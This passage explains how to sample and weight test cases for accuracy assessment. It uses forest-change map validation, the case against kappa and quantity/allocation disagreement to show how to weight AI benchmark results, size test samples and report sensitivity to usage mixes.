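Olofsson et al. and Tyukavina et al. both recommend stratified random sampling as a general-purpose design. The tester draws a separate random sample from each stratum. If the tester draws n_h of the N_h cases in stratum h, each case in that stratum has a known chance n_h/N_h of being selected.

The tester is free to set the n_h. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of cases. Optimal allocation, also named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, uses

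n_h = n W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

where n is the total sample, W_h is the stratum's share of the population, and S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) depends on the expected accuracy p_h. S_h is largest when accuracy is 50% and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The rule therefore sends more cases to strata that are large or hard to predict.

"Optimal" here means the smallest standard error, or typical sampling error, for one chosen estimate. In *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling*, Stehman (2012) examined maps with two classes, change and no change. He preferred optimal allocation for estimating overall accuracy or the area of change, but found equal allocation effective for estimating user's accuracy. A poor allocation makes some of these estimates less precise but doesn't bias any of them.

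### Planning a sample of 641 pixels

Olofsson and colleagues work through the choice for an invented map of forest change with ten million pixels. The map labels 2% of the area as deforestation, 1.5% as forest gain, 32% as stable forest and 64.5% as stable non-forest, so the two change classes cover only 3.5%. From experience with similar maps, they assume user's accuracies of 0.70, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, in the same order. They want a standard error of 0.01, or one percentage point, for overall accuracy. The required sample is

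n ≈ (Σ W_i S_i / 0.01)² = ((0.0092 + 0.0073 + 0.0960 + 0.1406) / 0.01)² ≈ 641

The change classes contribute less than 7% of the sum in brackets. Optimal allocation for overall accuracy would therefore give them only about 42 of the 641 pixels, even though the map's purpose is to show change. As a compromise, Olofsson and colleagues suggest setting aside 50 to 100 pixels for each rare class, then dividing the rest among the common classes in proportion to their area.

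The table shows the standard errors expected from five allocations. The first three error columns are in percentage points, and the last is in hectares.

| Allocation | Deforestation pixels in sample | Overall accuracy | User's accuracy, deforestation | User's accuracy, stable forest | Area of deforestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 160 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4,035 |
| 100 per change class | 100 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3,307 |
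| 75 per change class | 75 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 3,138 |
| 50 per change class | 50 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 3,125 |
| Proportional | 13 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 3,600 |

Proportional allocation is as good as any for estimating overall accuracy and best for stable forest, but it is almost no use for deforestation, where the standard error of 13.2 points gives a 95% margin of about ±26 points. Equal allocation is best for the user's accuracy of deforestation and worst for overall accuracy.

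Equal allocation also gives the least precise estimate of the area of deforestation, even though it samples the most pixels mapped as deforestation. This is because some deforestation lies where the map shows no change. Equal allocation samples only 160 of the 6.45 million pixels mapped as stable non-forest, so each deforested pixel found among them adds about 40,000 pixels to the estimated area. The plan with 75 pixels per change class samples 325 stable non-forest pixels, so each deforested pixel found there adds about 20,000, and chance has less effect. The same problem would arise in testing software that flags harmful messages. A sample of flagged messages shows how many of the flags are right, but the harmful messages the software missed are among the unflagged ones, and finding enough of them takes a large sample of unflagged messages.

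Olofsson and colleagues choose 75 pixels for each change class, which leaves 165 for stable forest and 325 for stable non-forest. They advise repeating the calculation with other assumptions, because nobody knows the accuracies beforehand. In their hypothetical results, user's accuracy for deforestation is 0.88, whereas they had assumed 0.70.

A pilot sample can replace some of the guesswork. Tyukavina and colleagues give an example from Nepal, where the aim was to estimate the area of forest loss with a standard error of 10% of that area. A pilot of 100 pixels in each of six strata gave a standard error of about 21%. The formula for optimal allocation then gave a total of 1,366 pixels, but none in the core of the stable forest, because the pilot had found no loss there. Without the pilot pixels, following the formula literally would have left 18% of the country with no chance of selection.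 Their protocol therefore replaces the zero with a small proportion such as 0.0001, which gives that stratum 22 pixels. AI testers should likewise keep sampling a condition in which a pilot found no errors.

The required sample grows quickly with the number of strata. Olofsson and colleagues point out that two maps with eight classes each allow 56 types of change, which would take 4,200 pixels at 75 per type. They suggest merging types into broader strata, such as all forest loss, when drawing the sample. An assessor can still report on each type afterwards, though less precisely.

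### How many cases an AI test needs

For a single condition, the usual planning formula is

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected accuracy, d is the desired margin of error, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. At 90% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 cases. A margin of ±2 points takes 864.

The number of cases needed also depends on the system's accuracy. For the document-reading assistant, a margin of ±5 points would take about 73 clean scans, 246 poor scans and 384 handwritten pages. Conditions with lower accuracy need more cases, up to a maximum at 50%, so a tester who doesn't know what accuracy to expect can plan for that maximum.

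The size of the population hardly affects precision unless the sample is a sizeable part of it. A sample of 138 pages would be enough whether a condition arises ten thousand or ten million times a month. Tyukavina and colleagues call it a common misconception that precision depends on the percentage sampled. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 50 cases per stratum, and 75 to 150 where user's accuracy is the priority. At 90% accuracy, 50 cases give a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

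These numbers hold only if the tester draws each case separately. Ten pages from the same letter share one person's handwriting, so they carry less information than ten pages from different letters. Map makers have the same problem when they sample blocks of neighbouring pixels to save on travel or imagery. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study of land cover area in which a block of 10 by 10 km gave no more information than 25 separate random points. A standard approximation of the equivalent number of separate cases is the total number of cases divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten pages per letter and a correlation of 0.3, 138 pages carry only about as much information as 37 pages drawn separately.

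Suppose the assistant's developer can check 600 pages, with the same shares and accuracies as before. The margins below are for 95% intervals, and the overall margins assume the developer weights each condition by its share of use.

| Allocation | Clean scans | Poor scans | Handwriting | Margin, overall | Margin, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 420 | 120 | 60 | ±2.4 | ±12.7 |
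| Optimal for overall accuracy | 324 | 170 | 106 | ±2.3 | ±9.5 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | ±2.5 | ±6.9 |

Moving from proportional to equal allocation nearly halves the margin of error for handwriting and barely changes the overall one. The main drawback is that the margin for clean scans grows from ±2.1 to ±3.0 points. Equal allocation is a good choice here because there are only three conditions and the rarest makes up a tenth of use. With many rare conditions, it would take too many cases from the common ones, and the compromise for the forest map would be safer. Testing every combination of conditions this thoroughly is impractical under any allocation, because 138 pages for each of the assistant's 1,440 combinations would take almost 199,000 pages.

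### Curated and random subsets of benchmarks

Cost is also a problem for tests that a computer can grade. Kawano and colleagues cite $9,337 in fees to run one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Researchers have therefore developed ways to pick a small subset of questions that predicts the full score. Anchor Points groups questions by how earlier models behaved on them and takes the one at the centre of each group. tinyBenchmarks fits a statistical model of the questions and the earlier models' abilities, then uses it to group the questions.

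Such methods help most when the subset is tiny. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models had to be on the full benchmark for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Anchor Points needed a gap of 6 points and the other methods roughly 15. But with ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart. By about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive on the larger benchmarks, and every method could separate models 2 points apart. Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 questions, when nearly half of its groups contained a single question and some large groups also had only one question to represent them.

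Predicting a model's actual score is harder if the model is unlike earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. When the new models came from the same pool as the old ones, choosing questions at random and fitting a regression to the old models' results cut the average error by 37% compared with a plain average of the sample. When the new models were more accurate than the old ones, no existing method consistently beat the plain average. A method adapted from other fields, which predicts the result on every question and then uses the random sample to correct the predictions, did so, but the gains were modest. Developers of leading models are usually testing models more accurate than earlier ones, so they have good reason to prefer a random sample, which doesn't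 depend on the new model resembling old ones.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, on 70 benchmarks, in *Random Is Almost Enough?*. When each method used a tenth of the questions from 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.2 points for random subsets, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for Anchor Points. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, random subsets were off by 5.5 points.

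However, a random draw is occasionally far off. Language models tend to fail the same questions, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing many random subsets, running a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions, and keeping the subset that best reproduces those models' average scores on the pool. This lowered the average errors to 2.7 points on text benchmarks and 4.8 on agent benchmarks. But selecting among draws changes each question's chance of inclusion, so the simple design-based argument no longer applies exactly.

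Dividing a benchmark into categories doesn't necessarily make the overall estimate more precise. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) found no gain in accuracy from keeping each category's share the same as in the full benchmark. It also recommends random sampling over its own selection method for an unbiased estimate of accuracy on a fixed budget. The assistant's numbers help explain the lack of gain. Its accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% across conditions, yet drawing 600 pages at random without strata would give an overall margin of ±2.6 points, compared with ±2.4 under proportional allocation. If the conditions differed less, the gain would almost vanish. Strata are more useful for ensuring that small conditions get enough cases.

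Most of these comparisons judge a subset by its overall score or by how it ranks models. Measuring either takes far fewer questions than measuring performance in each condition. A random 250 questions from MMLU-Pro would include about 18 per subject. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error in each subject would be about ±14 percentage points.

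## How should results be combined into an overall figure?

A tester who has deliberately oversampled rare conditions has to weight each condition's results by its share of the population to get an overall accuracy figure. Simply dividing the number of right answers by the number of cases would give the rare conditions too much weight.

### Weighting the forest-change sample

Olofsson and colleagues give results for 640 pixels in their invented example of a forest-change map. Each row below is a class on the map, and the four middle columns count the pixels with each reference label.

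| Class on map | Share of map | Deforestation | Forest gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Pixels checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 2.0% | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Forest gain | 1.5% | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 |
| Stable forest | 32.0% | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 |
| Stable non-forest | 64.5% | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 |

The map agrees with the reference label at 587 of the 640 sampled pixels, or 91.7%. But this figure describes the sample, in which the two change classes make up 23% of the pixels, though they cover only 3.5% of the map.

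To correct for this, the assessor divides by each pixel's chance of selection, as with any probability sample. If N_i of the map's N pixels belong to class i and the assessor checks n_i of them, the n_ij that have reference label j stand for n_ij N_i/n_i pixels. Dividing by N, and writing W_i for the class's share of the map, N_i/N, gives the estimated share of the whole area that the map labels i and the reference labels j:

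p_ij = W_i n_ij / n_i

This is an area-weighted estimate. Overall accuracy is the sum over the four correct cells:

0.020 × 66/75 + 0.015 × 55/75 + 0.320 × 153/165 + 0.645 × 313/325 = 0.947

Olofsson and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 95%, with a margin of error of 2 points. This is higher than the raw 91.7% because they oversampled the classes where the map is least accurate.

For producer's accuracy, the raw counts are wrong by much more, and in the other direction. The map correctly labels 66 of the 69 deforested pixels in the sample, which would give a producer's accuracy of 96%. However, those 66 represent 176,000 pixels on the map, while the three it missed come from the large stable classes and represent about 59,000. Producer's accuracy is therefore 176,000/235,000, or 75%, with a margin of 21 points. At the low end of that margin, the map could be missing almost half of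 the deforestation it was made to find, even though it is 95% accurate overall.

The same formula also improves estimates from a simple random sample, a use statisticians call post-stratification. Suppose the developer of the document-reading assistant draws 600 pages at random from its records and happens to get 75 handwritten pages instead of the expected 60, and 15 fewer clean scans than expected. At the accuracies assumed before, the plain average would be 86.4%. If the developer knows from its records that handwriting is 10% of all pages, it can weight the three results by the true shares and get 87.5%. Olofsson and colleagues recommend this because it generally gives more precise estimates.

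### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

Adding up the deforestation column of weighted estimates also gives the area of deforestation, which is 235,086 pixels, or 21,158 hectares. The map shows 18,000 hectares. That figure includes about 2,160 hectares that were not deforested and leaves out about 5,318 that were, so the corrected area is 18,000 − 2,160 + 5,318 = 21,158 hectares.

Anyone who simply counts the pixels labelled "deforestation" assumes that these two errors cancel. The correctly mapped area equals the mapped area times user's accuracy U, and it also equals the true area times producer's accuracy P. It follows that

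true area = mapped area × U / P

so the count is right only if U and P are equal. Nothing in the way a classifier works makes them equal. The count covers every pixel and has no sampling error, which makes it look exact, but the bias remains however many pixels the map has.

The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of 6,158 hectares, so the true area could be anywhere from 15,000 to about 27,300 hectares. Because that range includes the mapped 18,000 hectares, the sample doesn't establish that the map understates deforestation. About 95% of the variance comes from the two stable classes, where the assessors found just three deforested pixels. AREA2's *Stratified estimation of area and accuracy*, a software tutorial, gives an example with made-up data for Cambodia in which the sample shows that the map overstates forest loss. The map shows loss on 6.7% of the land, while the estimate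 is 5.2% with a margin of 1.2 percentage points.

### Reweighting an AI test

Once a developer has published accuracy by condition, customers can calculate an overall figure for their own mix of cases. Suppose an insurer's pages are 30% clean scans, 30% poor scans and 40% handwriting. The assistant's accuracy for the insurer would be

0.3 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%

compared with 87.5% on the developer's test. The calculation assumes that the insurer's handwritten pages are about as hard to read as the developer's, which someone would have to check.

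The margin of error changes too. If the developer had tested 600 pages in the original 70/20/10 mix, the margin for the insurer's figure would be ±5.5 points, because only 60 handwritten pages would account for 40% of the weight. With 200 pages of each kind, the margin would be ±3.4 points. Equal allocation therefore helps a developer whose customers have very different mixes.

A change in the mix of pages can also reverse the ranking of two systems. For example, the existing assistant, A, might have a competitor, B, that is right on 88% of clean scans, 80% of poor scans and 70% of handwritten pages.

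| Way of combining the results | Clean / poor / handwriting | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test mix | 70 / 20 / 10 | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Insurer's mix | 30 / 30 / 40 | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| Equal weight per condition | 33 / 33 / 33 | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Average rank (1 is best) | not applicable | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The difference between two systems' overall scores is Σ w_h (a_h − b_h), where w_h is the weight of condition h and a_h and b_h are the systems' accuracies in that condition. System A is 7 points more accurate than B on clean scans, 20 points less accurate on handwriting and equally accurate on poor scans. A therefore has the higher overall score only for customers with fewer than 35 handwritten pages per 100 clean scans. If one system were at least as accurate as the other in every condition, its overall score would be at least as high for any mix of conditions.

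Reversals like this are common among real models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, which labels 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural context. In a test of 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Some of those pairs must have been close enough for chance to reverse them. But models with nearly equal overall scores still differed within subjects. Among pairs within 5 points of each other in English, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, while the typical gap within a subject was 4.7.

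The mix of questions can also change the ranking of the newest models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored seven points below GPT-6.1 Terra overall, but it would score about eight points above it on an equal mix of mathematics and language questions. That lead is uncertain because there were so few questions of each kind.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the mix of easy and hard questions. It measures the mismatch between a benchmark and a target mix by how many questions would have to move along the difficulty scale, and how far. For example, if 30% of a benchmark's questions are at difficulty 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the target mix has them at 0.7, the mismatch is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The paper proves that this mismatch controls how distorted the scores are and how stable the ranking is.

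### The weights inside benchmark averages

Benchmark makers usually choose weights without stating them. Averaging over all questions gives each category a weight equal to its share of the questions, so a category with 500 questions counts ten times as much as one with 50. Averaging within each category first and then across the k categories gives each category a weight of 1/k. For assistant A, the second method raises the weight of handwriting from a tenth to a third and lowers the score from 87.5% to 75%.

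According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), the plain arithmetic mean is the default in many prominent collections of tests, including MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The weight of each subject then depends on what the collection contains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that more than half of the English MMLU covers the humanities and social science, whereas 76% of its Korean counterpart covers science and technology. A model could therefore score higher on the Korean test because it is good at science, even if its Korean is weaker than its English.

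Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) studied composite scores that combine many benchmarks. Adding third-party re-measurements of 13 benchmarks raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 34% to 44% under equal weighting, but only to 36% under a rule that gives less weight to benchmarks that resemble others.

Some benchmarks average ranks instead of scores because their tasks are measured in incompatible units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a computer vision benchmark, weights all datasets within a task equally regardless of size, ranks the models on each metric, and averages the ranks. This avoids combining different units but discards the size of the gaps between models. Assistants A and B tie on average rank because a 7-point lead on clean scans counts as much as a 20-point lead on handwriting.

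After settling the weights, a tester still has to decide whether the categories are the whole population or a sample of it. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, takes its tasks from 12 code repositories. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the tasks many times to see which models would still lead. Its conclusions held when the mix of repositories stayed fixed. When it resampled whole repositories, as if the 12 were a sample of a larger number, the leading group changed in some versions of SWE-bench. Twelve repositories are too few for a precise answer, but the result suggests that some leads are better established for those repositories than for software in general.

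Gans, an economist, illustrates the difference between averaging over categories and averaging over use in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

Gans (2026) imagines a bridge with spans that alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long, weak spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In his model, users likewise encounter an AI system's weak areas more often than a simple average over areas suggests. This result depends on his assumption that the system's knowledge is scattered at random. Developers who gather training data where demand is highest could produce the opposite pattern.

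### Where weights for real use come from

The best source of weights is a customer's records, such as a count of last year's pages by type. A developer with many customers can use its logs, and several companies now publish summaries of their logs. These summaries differ widely because they cover different products and count different things.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on OpenAI's consumer product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and programming was a relatively small share. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined OpenRouter, a service developers use to reach many companies' models. Programming grew there from about 11% of all tokens (the units of text that models process) in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year.

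The unit of counting explains part of the difference. Programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones. If whole programming requests were also three to four times as long, programming could account for half of the tokens but only 20% to 25% of the requests. Neither count is wrong, but a tester who wants to know what share of requests a model handles correctly needs to weight the results by requests.

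Language weights vary just as much. English accounted for 83% of OpenRouter's tokens, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in another language. A benchmark entirely in English would represent OpenRouter's traffic fairly well but ChatGPT's users badly.

Global shares may not suit a particular country either. A later study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that 18.5% of conversations in its Indian sample were for work, compared with the 27% Chatterji and colleagues reported worldwide. Its Indian participants were younger and more often students, so the gap partly reflects who took part. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media account for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

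Usage also changes, sometimes within days. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows personal use rising from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Over longer periods, new products change how people use AI. Media's share of OpenAI usage grew after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows coding moving from the company's chat product to automated workflows. A report should therefore give the date and product for each weight.

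Developers can update the weight they give each condition without repeating the test, as long as accuracy within each condition has stayed the same. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) makes this easier because it is updated regularly, and the latest update is based on messages from September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

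Companies use automatic classifiers to sort conversations by topic, so classification errors can bias all these shares, just as they can bias areas calculated by counting pixels on a map. On OpenRouter, for example, the classifier reads no more than the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, for a sample of about 0.25% of prompts from users who agreed to share data. If it misses more programming requests than it wrongly adds, the published programming share is too low. As with maps, the remedy is to have people check a probability sample of the classified conversations and correct the shares with the formula for area.

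### Showing how much the weights matter

Since nobody knows the weights exactly, a report should show how the overall figure changes with them. If a share δ of the cases moves from condition i to condition j, the overall figure changes by δ(a_j − a_i). For assistant A, moving 10% of the pages from clean scans to handwriting lowers the figure by 0.1 × 45, or 4.5 points. Moving the same share from clean to poor scans lowers it by only 1.5 points. The developer should therefore focus on finding out what share of its customers' pages are handwritten.

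Reporting accuracy over a plausible range of mixes is more informative than reporting it for a single mix. With poor scans fixed at 20% and handwriting anywhere from 5% to 20%, assistant A's accuracy runs from 89.8% down to 83%. That spread is wider than the sampling margin of ±2.4 points for 600 pages, and testing more pages would not narrow the spread. A comparison should also state the mix at which the assistants' ranking changes. A leads B throughout this range, but B overtakes it once handwriting reaches about 21%.

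*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that use software tools on financial tasks, shows how to do this for a ranking. Its overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics. The paper recalculates the ranking of 13 models with each metric left out in turn, with the weights rebalanced between groups of metrics, and with the median in place of the mean. The median ranking had a correlation of 0.974 with the original ranking, so only one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. The choice of weights evidently matters little for that leaderboard.

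Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar proposal for a test of artificial general intelligence that gives ten abilities 10% each. He argues that equal weighting is "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally", and asks laboratories to publish the equal-weight score beside one with weights drawn from research on human intelligence. His main example is a system that can't store new long-term memories yet loses only 10 points. But his own illustrative weights give long-term storage 7%, so the system would lose only 7 points under them. In another example, a made-up profile of ten scores, equal weights give 69.5 and his give 71.3. Publishing both scores is useful, though his weights are no easier to defend than equal ones.

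### The case for one figure

A buyer who must choose between two assistants has to combine their results somehow. If vendors publish 30 separate results and no overall figure, each can advertise the conditions in which it leads. An overall figure with weights fixed in advance applies the same rule to every vendor. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* criticizes averages but calls them "vital for high-level progress tracking".

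Overall rankings also face a theoretical objection. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements in every possible case. Suppose one test ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) argues that real results need not include every possible pattern, and identifies conditions under which a meaningful overall ranking exists. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, whereas a weighted mean of accuracies uses the size of the differences between models, measured in a common unit. The weighted mean is the chance that the system is right on a case drawn at random from the stated mix. A score that combines accuracy with cost and speed can't be interpreted this way.

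Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that combining measures is always partly a value judgment. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Any weighting of false alarms against missed cancers implies a decision about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Reporting the two errors separately makes the performance easier to see, but whoever then sets a minimum acceptable score for each measure makes the same choice.

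They are right about the costs of errors, but once a buyer has named a target population, the share of handwritten pages in it is a fact to be estimated. The value judgments are about whose use to include and how bad each error is. The second judgment can change which of the two assistants is better. Per 100 pages of the developer's own test mix, A makes 7.5 errors on scans and 5 on handwriting, while B makes 12.4 and 3. If all errors are equally bad, A is better. If an error on a handwritten page does more than about two and a half times as much harm as one on a scan, B is better, even though the mix and both assistants' accuracy are unchanged. If a report states the shares and costs separately, readers can accept the shares and still dispute the costs.

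Averages are also a problem in rankings because a gain anywhere can make up for a weakness elsewhere. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* analyses how far a developer can climb a leaderboard by training a model specifically for some of its tests. On a leaderboard of ten tests, a model whose average is two points behind the leader's could catch up by gaining 20 points on one test. For the same reason, a buyer who can't tolerate frequent errors on handwriting should set a minimum score for that condition before comparing averages. A minimum of 60% would rule out assistant A, however many clean scans the buyer had.

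Some leaderboards let readers choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) mentions a recent prototype in which users reweight groups of prompts and the site recalculates the ranking. This suits buyers who know their own mix of prompts. But vendors can also search for weights that rank their product first, so a public ranking still needs default weights, fixed before the results are known.

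## Why did remote sensing turn against kappa, and does the case apply to AI?

Correct weights don't solve the problem of rare classes. If little has changed in a region, a map that misses all the change can still have a high overall accuracy. In the 1980s many remote sensing researchers thought kappa was a better single number, because it corrects for chance agreement. The field has since turned against it, but AI researchers are starting to use it to check LLM judges.

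### How kappa works and why map makers adopted it

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at the rates they actually used. For a map, the classifier takes the place of one person and the reference labels take the place of the other, so p_o is simply overall accuracy.

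In Stehman's land-and-water example, multiplying each class's share of the map by its share of the reference labels and adding the products gives an expected agreement of 0.72 × 0.68 + 0.28 × 0.32 = 0.58. Overall accuracy is 0.82, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.57. A perfect map has a kappa of 1, and a map that does no better than random labels has a kappa of 0. Kappa's most attractive property is that a map showing no change anywhere gets exactly 0, because its expected agreement equals its overall accuracy.

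Congalton in the United States and Chrisman in Britain brought kappa into remote sensing around 1980, according to *On Chance-Adjusted Measures for Accuracy Assessment in Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Jiang and Liu, 2011). Supporters argued it allowed fair comparisons between maps with different numbers of classes, since guessing is right more often with two classes than with ten. They also believed it used every cell of the confusion matrix. Statisticians had worked out its variance, so researchers could test whether two maps differed by more than chance. Landis and Koch had also published a scale for interpreting it in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect".

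### The objections to correcting for chance

Foody has criticised kappa for almost three decades. In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison* (2020), he rejected seven arguments for it. His most basic objection is that chance is irrelevant to an accuracy assessment. A map user needs to know whether a label is right, and a label that is right by luck is as useful as any other correct label. Türk, another critic, called such labels a windfall gain.

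Cohen's estimate of chance agreement also fits maps badly. It is calculated from the totals for each class, which include correct labels that weren't due to chance. An accurate map of a mostly forested region labels most of it "forest" because most of it is forest, yet the formula counts much of that agreement as chance.

Foody's *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment* (1992) measured how the definition of chance affects the agreement coefficient, using a matrix of 659 cases in four classes that Congalton and colleagues had published. Overall accuracy was 76.6%, expected agreement was 0.41 and kappa was 0.60. If chance instead means guessing evenly among the four classes, expected agreement falls to 0.25 and the coefficient rises to 0.69.

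This alternative is also flawed because it is a linear rescaling of overall accuracy, as Stehman pointed out in 1997, and so can't change the ranking of maps that have the same number of classes. Stehman also showed that kappa uses only the diagonal and the totals of the matrix, so different patterns of confusion can produce the same value. In the matrix that Foody reanalysed, only 8 of the 72 cases labelled "water" really were water, which a reader would not suspect from either 0.60 or 0.69.

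Significance tests didn't give kappa an advantage either, because overall accuracy also has a variance and can be tested too. The usual test for comparing two kappas also assumes separate samples, whereas researchers often check both maps at the same points.

Jiang and Liu add that kappa and overall accuracy correlate strongly in published studies, and conclude that they provide much the same information. This seems to contradict Foody's complaint that kappa varies greatly among maps with the same accuracy. Both can be true, because expected agreement probably differs little among maps with several common classes. The two measures diverge when one class dominates, which is when people most wanted to use kappa.

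### Three maps that are 95% accurate

Foody invented three two-class matrices of 1,000 cases each to show how far they can diverge. The accuracies in the table are for the class of interest.

| Map | Found | False alarms | Missed | Correctly left out | Kappa | Producer's accuracy | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class, none missed | 475 | 50 | 0 | 475 | 0.900 | 100% | 90% |
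| Rare class, none found | 0 | 25 | 25 | 950 | −0.026 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare class, many false alarms | 40 | 47 | 2 | 911 | 0.597 | 95% | 46% |

(Foody prints 0.592 for the last kappa, but his counts give 0.597, which is also the midpoint of his confidence interval.)

At 95% accuracy, kappa can range from −0.026 to 0.900, which spans every level of Landis and Koch's scale. Foody most emphasizes the map with many false alarms. Its producer's accuracy is about 95% for both classes, high enough to meet a demanding target, yet its agreement is only "moderate" on the scale.

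A defender of kappa could fairly reply that 47 of the 87 cases to which that map gives the rare label are wrong, so an agency that sent an inspector to each of them would waste more than half its trips. Kappa is low because of these errors, but Foody's target misses them because it leaves out user's accuracy. Kappa is also a fair measure of the map that never finds the rare class. Its value there is negative, which Foody himself concedes could usefully highlight a poor classification.

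But user's accuracy shows the weakness directly, as an easily understood percentage. Kappa also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed cases. If the map had 2 false alarms and 47 missed cases, kappa would still be 0.597, although user's accuracy would be 95% and producer's accuracy 46%. An agency would respond very differently to those two faults.

Kappa also doesn't reliably reveal when a map with several classes does poorly on a rare one. For a hypothetical forest-change map from Olofsson and colleagues, the area-weighted estimates give a kappa of 0.89, or "almost perfect", but the map shows only about 75% of the deforestation.

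### Quantity and allocation disagreement

Pontius and Millones called for kappa's abandonment in *Death to Kappa* (2011) and proposed replacing it with two measures. *Quantity disagreement* is the part of the error that comes from mapping too much or too little of each class. *Allocation disagreement* is the part that comes from putting the classes in the wrong places, given those amounts. *An Exploration of Some Pitfalls of Thematic Map Assessment* (2018) explains that the two add up to the overall error. If m_i is the share of the map labelled as class i and r_i is that class's share in the reference labels, then

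Q = ½ Σ |m_i − r_i|

and allocation disagreement is the overall error minus Q.

In Foody's map of the common class, all 50 errors are false alarms, so the entire 5% error is quantity disagreement. In the map that never finds the rare class, 25 false alarms cancel 25 missed cases, so the total area is exactly right and all 5% is allocation disagreement. The map with many false alarms has 4.5 points of quantity disagreement and 0.4 of allocation disagreement.

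This division is more useful than kappa because different users care about different parts. Someone adding up deforestation for a national report needs low quantity disagreement, since that error biases an area calculated by counting pixels. Someone sending out inspectors needs both kinds of disagreement to be low. But like any measure for the whole map, the two figures can make an error in a rare class look small, so readers also need the accuracy of each class. The map with a quantity disagreement of 4.5 points shows the rare class on 8.7% of the area, more than double the true 4.2%.

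### Kappa depends on prevalence

The argument that did most to undermine kappa is that it depends on how common each class is, a weakness it was meant to correct. Foody considers a classifier with a producer's accuracy of 90% for both classes. Kappa is 0.80 if the classes are equally common, 0.59 if one of them covers 10% of the area, 0.43 at 5% and 0.14 at 1%, even though the classifier recognises each class equally well throughout. A researcher who finds a lower kappa in one region than in another therefore can't tell whether the classifier did worse there or the class was rarer.

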